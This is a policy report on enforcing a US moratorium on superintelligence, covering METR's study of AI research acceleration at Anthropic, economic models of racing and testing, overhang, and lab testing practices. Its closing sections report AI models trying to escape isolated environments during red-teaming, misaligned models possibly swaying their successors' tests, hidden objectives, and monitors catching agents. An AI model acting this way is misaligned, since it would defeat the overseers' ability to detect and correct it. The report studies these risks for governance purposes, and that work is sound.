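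A moratorium is even harder to enforce on open-weight models, because their developers have already released the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the Act's threshold. Anyone who downloaded the model can still fine-tune it. The pause would make that illegal, but fine-tuning uses too little electricity to show up in power data, and the government doesn't know who has copies.

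An essay from RAND argues that rules for frontier labs can't control this wider ecosystem of millions of models and agents "spreading faster than any government can track". The essay calls the whole collection a distributed superintelligence that already exists, using the word far more broadly than any of the bills do. Its narrower point about enforcement is right, because a moratorium can stop American companies from releasing stronger open models but can't recall those already released.

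This is a bigger problem for people who worry about weapons or hacking, where even an older model may help, than for people who mainly fear superintelligence. The open models of 2024 are far from superintelligent.

### Capability triggers and METR's study of Anthropic

Inspectors can count chips, but measuring a model's capabilities requires testing it, and the tester is usually the company that would be in trouble if the test found something. The best available example of an outside check is METR's study of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because the Act's first precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

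In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

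The later study had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and code statistics, and interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi reproduces this list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

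#### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks to put old and new models on one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models rose on this scale 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though METR considered this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

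The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people who like a tool may well exaggerate its benefits. But it could be true even if research overall only doubled in speed. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall to 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half of what it was. Still, a regulator who used the staff's figure would get a very different impression from one who used the benchmarks.

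#### What METR could not establish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an overall estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

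The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR warned that progress on messier work might be slower, and that its own team did not entirely agree. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

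Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from a report of about 100 pages. It also declined a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is fair, and a safety regulator might make the same decision, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

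#### Would this be enough for a court?

Suppose Congress defined "greatly accelerate" as making research at least twice as fast, and AI causes 80% of any increase in speed. If the overall speed-up is 2, AI alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and the model is legal. If the speed-up is 3, AI alone makes research 2.6 times as fast, and the model is illegal. If it is 1.3, AI's share is only about 1.24, well below the limit. METR considers all three speed-ups plausible, which would make it hard for an American prosecutor to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

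A lower limit would be easier to enforce but would cover many more tools. The department might instead use the finding to order a closer investigation, which needs less proof than a prison sentence.

Companies' own thresholds are no easier to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version of that August risk report understated the acceleration. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic and METR had much of the same data, so better access to data alone would not have settled whether the threshold had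 been crossed.

Unlike METR, a government department could demand records, question employees under oath and publish its conclusions without the company's consent. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. But METR got a lot of voluntary help. It believes that the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up, and both spent considerable time collecting data for it. A company that expected the results to lead to its prosecution might help less, and it might avoid collecting some of the data.

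METR's study took 11 weeks. Anthropic finished training three new internal models over the summer and autumn, one of them between September and October. A regulator working at this speed could finish testing a model after the developer had already trained a more capable one.

The study also makes the compute problem look worse. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year and the pace doubled, a year's improvement would be ninefold, and after two years a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with 1.2 × 10²³ operations. This is only a rough warning, because it treats a benchmark trend at one company as a general rate of algorithmic progress. But a regulator that adjusts its threshold once a year would need to know if efficiency were improving at anything like this rate.

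### Relocation and foreign competition

A national moratorium might push some AI work abroad. American criminal laws usually don't apply outside the country unless Congress says they do, so an American moratorium bill would need to state whether it covers American citizens and subsidiaries overseas. Moving a frontier lab is difficult because the company needs a large supply of chips and power in the new country, and many of its researchers may not want to go. Export controls could make the chips harder to get. Most companies would probably wait out a six-month pause, but relocation would become much more attractive if the pause lasted several years, and other governments might offer subsidies.

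A national pause wouldn't bind rival companies already based in other countries. This is the most common objection to such a pause, and AI companies make it too. Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. It argued that one company halting alone would change only who is in the lead. Anthropic has accepted a short unilateral slowdown, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but it has not offered an open-ended one.

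How quickly a pause would erase the American lead depends on the size of the lead and on how rivals make progress. Suppose the best Chinese labs are eight months behind. If they keep advancing at their normal speed while American labs stand still, they catch up in eight months. If half of their progress comes from learning from American models, as Casar's reply to the objection implies, they take about 16 months. McCandlish's worry about giving others a roadmap supports the idea that rivals benefit from American labs' discoveries. But the Act's pause has no fixed end, so its supporters can't promise that it would end before the lead was gone.

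Supporters can also question how much the lead matters, because if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the country that builds it first may be no better off than the one that comes second. The argument for racing therefore assumes either that the leader could control what it builds or that weaker systems along the way would give it a decisive military or economic advantage. People who expect the weaker systems to matter most have good reason to reject a unilateral pause, even if they would ban superintelligence itself.

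#### Treaties and export controls

A treaty would bind the rivals as well, and the American bill directs the government to seek one. The United States has leverage because Nvidia is an American company and the most advanced chip factories depend on equipment from a few allied countries.

Export controls can slow a rival but can't make it stop, and they may complicate a later agreement. A country that can't buy foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, and inspectors would find those harder to count than chips bought from a foreign seller who keeps records. China has put a lot of effort into its own chip industry since the controls began. A government that wants a treaty might eventually have to offer some access to chips in exchange for inspections.

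The current US government opposes a halt of any kind, and its voluntary process for sharing models before release doesn't give officials a way to enforce one. In the speech in which Trump promised the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, he also announced that American documents should use "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. Common Dreams thought he was unaware that the word has a specific meaning. His remarks are good evidence that he opposes restrictions on AI in general, but weaker evidence of whether he would want to build a system that nobody could control.

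China's government has been more supportive of international AI governance, at least in principle. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step required much of China or involved inspections. China has given no public sign that it would let foreigners monitor its data centres or that it would stop frontier training, even if the United States did. An American pause might make China more willing to do so, but nobody has good evidence about how its leaders would respond.

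### Is dissolving a company a credible threat?

The Act would let the government close a company that broke the law. For Anthropic, which Common Dreams quotes Bullock as calling a "trillion-dollar company", closure would be a far larger loss than any ordinary fine. But companies also consider how likely a punishment is, so if officials are reluctant to close them, the threat of closure may deter them less than a fine would. For example, a 1% chance of losing a trillion dollars is an expected loss of $10 billion, while a 50% chance of a $50 billion fine is an expected loss of $25 billion.

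They would have good reasons to be reluctant. Closing a large AI company would cut off its customers, possibly including hospitals and government agencies. Thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong would lose their jobs. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and closing a publicly traded company would also cost pension funds and small investors money.

The government can destroy a major firm by prosecuting it, but the case of Arthur Andersen shows why officials might not want to do so again. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The firm, which had about 85,000 employees worldwide, collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. After the case, prosecutors made more use of agreements that let a large company avoid conviction if it paid a fine and changed its practices.

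Dissolving a company wouldn't necessarily remove the danger either, because its models, chips and researchers would still exist. Its creditors would want to sell the assets, and a rival would probably hire the staff. The department would have to take control of the prohibited model before the company was wound up, and a court would have to decide what to do with the other assets.

The threat is most credible for a flagrant violation, such as a secret attempt to build superintelligence after the government had ordered the company to stop. It is least credible when experts disagree about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research. For violations between these extremes, prison for executives is a more credible threat, because the company and its customers can carry on without those executives. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to bring charges,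 so an administration that opposed the law might barely enforce it.

For most violations, an order to stop a particular training run would be more useful than either penalty. It does little damage if the regulator turns out to be wrong, since the company can resume the run later. But the regulator has to learn about the run before it finishes. A run at the Act's threshold takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s, and newer chips are faster, so a regulator who received chip and cloud records every three months would often find out too late.

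## What economic theory predicts about testing under a moratorium

A regulator who finds out about training runs late has to rely heavily on what companies discover about their own models. Nobody has observed how companies would test under a moratorium, but economists have studied similar choices, such as how much safety a competitor gives up to win a race and whether a seller tests a product when a bad result would hurt sales. A separate argument, mostly from people who write about AI risk, is that a pause would leave too little time for testing once it ended.

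No known published study has tested any of these predictions on AI companies. The theory is most useful for working out which details of a law would encourage or discourage testing.

### Why competition can lower safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

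Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

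When μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) and *e* (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. A large μ also makes the race safer, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. Competition therefore lowers safety in this model only if skipping precautions helps a team get ahead and the team cares enough about losing.

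Later models are more realistic. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower as well as more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover a developer ignored safety, in which case nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in the model, giving firms more resources may improve safety when there are few of them, because they can do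 more safety work alongside development. A compute cap on a handful of companies could therefore lead them to cut safety work.

#### Should rivals know about each other's models?

Companies might learn a lot about their rivals from a moratorium with registers and inspections. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if everyone knows everyone's capabilities. When the runner-up is close behind, the leader has to cut safety until the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own.

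Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race, and if it is high, they both hold back even without a law. At intermediate risk, they can keep racing or keep holding back. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

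The main difference is that teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep reacting to each other. A long pause looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, so openness about internal AI models would probably help companies trust the pause. Their firms also know how large the risk is, but real companies have to estimate it, partly through safety tests. A company that tests poorly may race because it wrongly thinks the risk is low.

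### What changes when everyone has to stop

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing labs with three labs under a common speed rule. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The rule that is best for the labs as a group cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, close to a halt. Labs under this rule finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

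These numbers are illustrative, since the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment. If the racing risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. A short delay also reduces the risk much less than a long one. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%.

In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, where a total hazard of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the gap comes from the prize for commercial leadership, which a lab is less likely to win if it slows down alone. The rest arises because each lab ignores the two-thirds of the danger it creates that falls on the other two labs. Under the common rule, all three slow down together, so no lab falls behind, and all of the danger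 is taken into account.

If one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce capability research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule for all labs. This supports the view that voluntary pauses by single companies do some good but are a poor substitute for a binding halt.

Gan also models a requirement for more safety work with no speed limit. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the share spent on capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no speed limit. Real labs would probably shift less compute to capability research. Labs in the model keep no compute for customers,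 which makes sense for them only because the model leaves out customer revenue.

A more serious problem with using Gan's model to predict testing is that it fixes the share of compute that labs spend on safety. A pause helps in the model because labs have more months to learn, so the model can't be used to predict whether a company would keep up its safety work during a halt. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level, but only to gain an advantage in the race. A halt would remove that reason to neglect tests without giving companies a reason to pay for them. And if everyone knows when the halt will end, companies may spend it preparing for the next race.

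The closest experimental evidence comes from a simplified game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the race models, but the participants, unlike companies, had no board, lawyers or safety team. If companies behave similarly, a regulator should watch the labs that are behind when a pause begins, as well as the leaders.

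### Why a company might prefer not to know

Even without a race, a company may avoid a test because of what it would have to do with a bad result. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller avoids testing its product only if the law would make it disclose the result.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains a version of the problem in which testing costs money. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Customers suspect a silent company of hiding a bad result but can't be sure, because some silent companies never ran a test. Mandatory disclosure removes the option of withholding results, which makes a test worth less to the company, so fewer companies pay for one. The public then sees all the results, but from fewer tests.

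Polinsky and Shavell find the same discouraging effect under negligence, where a company pays for harm only if it was careless. The effect disappears under strict liability, where the company always pays, because customers know they will be compensated and so news about risk doesn't affect what they buy. Strict liability can solve the problem for ordinary products such as toasters, but not for a catastrophe, because no AI company could compensate everyone.

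*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) gives a reason not to assume that more testing is always better. In its model, people who can keep their findings private spend too much on gathering information, because some of it only tells them early about something that would have happened anyway. This is less of a worry for dangerous-capability tests, because a company that learns its model can help someone make a weapon can prevent harm by acting on the result.

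These papers are about ordinary products, where a bad test result loses the seller some sales. Under a law like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a company could lose the whole model, so its reason not to test could be much stronger. On the other hand, a regulator might search for prohibited traits more actively than customers search for defects. The empirical study of mandatory disclosure that Polinsky and Shavell cite (Mathios, 2000) measured consumers' choices, not how much companies tested.

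### A worked example

The following example is hypothetical and doesn't come from any of these papers. A company has a new model worth V = 100. The law prohibits a certain trait, which the model has with probability p = 0.2. A test costs c = 2 and always detects the trait.

If the company finds the trait, it obeys the law and gives up the model, losing V. But it avoids accidents that would have cost it B = 10 on average. If it doesn't test, someone else, such as an inspector or a whistleblower, discovers the trait with probability *q*. The company then loses the model and pays a fine of F = 200.

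When the trait is present, not testing costs the company *q*(V + F) + B on average, while finding the trait costs it V. The test is therefore worth its price if

p[*q*(V + F) − V + B] > c.

With these numbers, the company is better off looking for the trait only if 0.2 × (300*q* − 90) is more than 2, so *q*, the chance that others find it, has to be more than one third.

The price of the test hardly affects whether the company runs it. Even if the test were free, the company would run it only if *q* were above 0.30, so subsidies for testing would achieve little. The value of the model, V, matters much more. If a pause prevents the company from selling a new model for a while, V might fall from 100 to 50, and the company would then test if *q* were above 0.20. A pause could therefore encourage testing because the company would have less money to lose.

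B is low here because it includes only the company's own losses from an accident. If those losses were above 110, the company would test even if nobody else could ever find the trait. But most of the harm from an AI accident might fall on other people, and B leaves that harm out, just as a racing lab counts only part of the danger it creates.

The table shows how different laws would change the result. Each row makes one change to the original example.

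| Change | The company tests if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.33 |
| Passing the test earns a permission worth 20 | 0.07 |
| The company faces an expected penalty of 14 for skipping the test | 0.10 |
| The fine is only 50 for a company that didn't know | 0.67 |
| The fine is 400 for a company that chose not to look | 0.20 |
| Reporting the trait leads to an expected penalty of 20 | 0.40 |
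| The company can remove the trait for 30 and keep the model | 0.10 |

#### Permission and mandatory tests

If a company needs a good result to get permission for something worth G = 20, the test has an extra expected benefit of (1 − p)G = 16. At *q* = 0.1, this raises the left side of the formula from −12 to 4, which is more than the test costs, so the company tests. If a moratorium instead ends when a government department finishes hiring staff, the company gains nothing by passing the test, so G is zero.

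The law can also punish a company for skipping the test, whether or not its model has the trait. This should be easier to enforce than a ban on the trait, because an inspector can ask to see the test records. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of 28 gives the expected penalty of 14 in the table.

But the company could instead run a weak test that costs the same and detects the trait only 20% of the time. At *q* = 0.1, and with the permission available, the company expects to gain 2 from the strong test and 14.8 from the weak one, because with the weak test it is less likely to lose its model and more likely to pass. A reward for passing therefore leads the company to test more but also to prefer easier tests. *Test Design*, an economics paper on certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a higher standard could give buyers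 better information.

A regulator could choose the test, but its rules might soon become outdated. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mandatory disclosure would not harm testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly. In practice, the government regulates only some testing. For example, American bicycle manufacturers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them with a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. A law that listed ten questions to ask an AI model could easily leave similar gaps.

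#### Recklessness and protected reports

Liability for recklessness could encourage or discourage testing. If courts reduce the fine to 50 for a company that never learned of the danger, testing is worthwhile only if *q* is above two thirds. If they treat a deliberate failure to test as reckless and double the normal fine to 400, the threshold falls to 0.20. The British draft's recklessness rule is closer to the tougher approach.

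Much larger penalties, such as dissolving the company, would lower the threshold further if officials were willing to use them. With a fine of 2,000, the company would test if there were even a 5% chance that someone else would find the trait.

The example assumes that a company faces no punishment if it finds the trait and gives up the model, but under a ban on possession, it might already have broken the law by then. An expected penalty of 20 for reporting raises the threshold to 0.40. Protecting reported findings removes that penalty, but the company still loses the model. It helps more if the law also gives the company time to remove the trait safely, which lowers the threshold to 0.10 when removal costs 30. This only works if the regulator can check that the trait is gone.

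The assumption that the company obeys the law matters a great deal. At *q* = 0.1, hiding the trait costs an average of 0.1 × 300 + 10 = 40, while giving up the model costs 100, so a company that cared only about money would hide a bad result. Without a reward for passing, it wouldn't pay for a test, because the result could not change its decision. With a reward, it would run the test, publish a good result and hide a bad one, as sellers do under voluntary disclosure. Hiding a bad result would be much harder if outside evaluators ran the test and reported directly to the regulator.

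Real companies also test for reasons the example leaves out. Tests can help engineers improve a product, customers may ask for them, and many researchers want to know whether their model is dangerous. The example shows whether a law raises or lowers the incentive to test, but these other motives might outweigh that effect.

### The overhang argument

Some opponents of a pause worry more about the months after it than about testing during it. They argue that chips and better methods would accumulate while companies were not allowed to train larger models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it. When the pause ended, labs could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once, and AI might improve suddenly.

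*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that if progress comes in jumps, people have much less time to evaluate a system, improve it and intervene. It adds that researchers would have spent the pause studying older models, and their tests might not work well on a far more capable one.

If the available compute doubles every six months, labs will have four times as much after a one-year pause and about 1,000 times as much after five years. With four times as many chips, a training run that used to take a month takes about a week. Extra chips can also speed up automated tests, but they do little to speed up interviews, expert reviews or arguments about what a result means. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

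#### How large would the jump be?

The size of the jump depends on whether labs return to their old trend or only to their old speed. After a two-year pause, a full catch-up would compress two years of progress into a short period, while a return to the old speed would leave AI permanently two years behind the old trend. *Cruxes for overhang* puts the answer "somewhere in the middle". A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly suggests progress might catch up gradually and only in part. One reason is that labs learn from each generation of models how to build the next, and can't gain all of that experience by waiting.

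History offers little support for a large jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that leapt ahead after an interruption and summed up the answer as "No". The discussion of that post mentions the land speed record as a partial exception, though the jump didn't last, and the US navy between the world wars as another possible case. This is evidence against treating overhang as a general law, but it isn't decisive, because few older technologies depended on something that grew as fast as AI compute.

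The size of the overhang also depends on the type of pause. A pause on training alone, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, probably creates the largest overhang, because companies can keep buying chips to serve customers. Halting data centre construction or research on better methods would limit the overhang directly, but would be harder to accept politically.

#### Could an overhang make development safer?

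The same extra compute could also help with safety. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same basic model as the paper on racing. In that model, safety research can continue during a pause, and a lab reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would have had without the pause.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates the effect of a pause during which researchers learn nothing. The lab's existing model remains a danger while the lab waits. After the pause, extra compute takes the lab through each dangerous stage faster, so it spends less time with each model. In the paper's example, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 later, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. But if the pause starts after about month 13 of the 18-month period, the risk rises, because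 the lab is then waiting with a much more dangerous model.

This answer to the overhang argument depends on an assumption that critics would reject. In the model, the danger of building a more capable system depends on how much more capable it is, not on how quickly the lab builds it. Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if danger grows more than proportionally with speed. A shortage of testing time could cause this. If evaluators need two months per model and a new one arrives every two weeks, most models will go into use before anyone has tested them properly.

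A law could deal with this by limiting speed after the pause as well as during it. In Gan's model, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and could spend the rest on safety research and testing. Few labs would choose this if their rivals were racing, so the regulator would have to require it. Under the American bill's licensing system, the department could reject any plan for a very large jump in compute, and allow the next increase only after evaluators had finished testing the previous model.

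## How labs test without a moratorium, and what testing laws have changed

Measuring how a moratorium changed safety testing would require a record of how labs test without one. That record is patchy, because labs publish far more about what their tests found than about how long the tests took. It still suggests that by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing models at earlier stages than in 2025. Several laws require some testing or disclosure without stopping development, so they offer a rough comparison with a pause.

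### How long the tests last

In April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

The six-month and "days" figures probably don't measure the same thing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4's six months as a period of internal use as well as safety testing, and labs usually keep improving a model during such a period. The "days" figure is how long evaluators had with a model. Testing may well have become shorter, but probably by less than the difference between the two figures.

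More recent examples fall in between. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025, though OpenAI's own staff may have tested it for longer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. Two models are too few to show a trend, and Delaney and colleagues note that it is often unknown how long companies used recent models internally.

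The number of weeks is also a crude measure of testing. A lab can run automated tests on thousands of copies of a model at once, so a week of testing in 2026 might cover more than a month did in 2023. The testing might also be worse, if the tests are easy to run but don't reveal much. Anthropic argued in a 13 November paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

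Labs now run a wide range of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two models, has sections on jailbreaks, mental health and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). It also includes alignment tests, such as tests of whether the models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users.

### Testing before internal use

In April 2025, it was unclear whether companies assessed the models they used internally as thoroughly as the ones they released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised this question and predicted that companies would tend to discover problems with internal systems only after something failed. The paper noted that this was partly speculation, since outsiders could see so little. The break-ins of 2026 fit the prediction fairly well.

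OpenAI has since described a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. Under this process, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. It says responsible frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environment.

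In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for starting even earlier, with developers required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI.

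Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company reviews models before deploying them internally. Amodei has since added a minimum 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successor.

Both companies are describing their own rules, and a review is only as reliable as the tests it uses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI agents also generate some of the test data and summarise the results, so a misaligned model might be able to influence the tests of its successor. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from more demand for outside testing, but much of their evidence comes from the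 companies' own publications.

Labs also monitor models while staff use them, because tests before internal use can miss problems. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Monitoring can limit the damage from a bad model, but it is a poor replacement for finding the problem before the model has access to company systems.

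### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive answers without holding a copy of the model. Some also get versions of the model that refuse fewer requests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that API access reveals little about how a developer uses the model internally.

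*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that testing only a model's outputs misses some risks. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while a team with only API access didn't.

More access doesn't help every test equally, though. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit and varied how much access each network had to the target model. In tests on four large language models, access to one layer of a model's internal activity was crucial for detecting lies, but deeper access added little. For kinds of lies the detector hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, but using a larger detector did.

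Access mattered most for catching a dishonest developer. In that experiment, a developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The models were small classifiers, so the result may not carry over directly to chatbots. It is still relevant to a moratorium because a company that could lose its model after a bad result has more reason to cheat.

In 2026, outsiders began to work inside the companies, at first on a very small scale:

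- In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.
- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

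The second review was the only external investigation of what was then the best-known AI accident. The researchers had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR's later study of Anthropic was much longer, but Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on how much compute the company devotes to safety was dropped partway through. This is unfortunate, because a change in safety compute would be one of the clearest signs of how a pause had affected a lab. OpenAI signed up four organisations for longer assessments in November, but with less access than Altman had promised, as thezvi complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

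### Which results have delayed a model

Labs have held back at least two prominent models because of test results. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

Despite that delay, OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The article also describes an Axios investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' discussions. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public. These accounts are anonymous but consistent with what both companies have said publicly.

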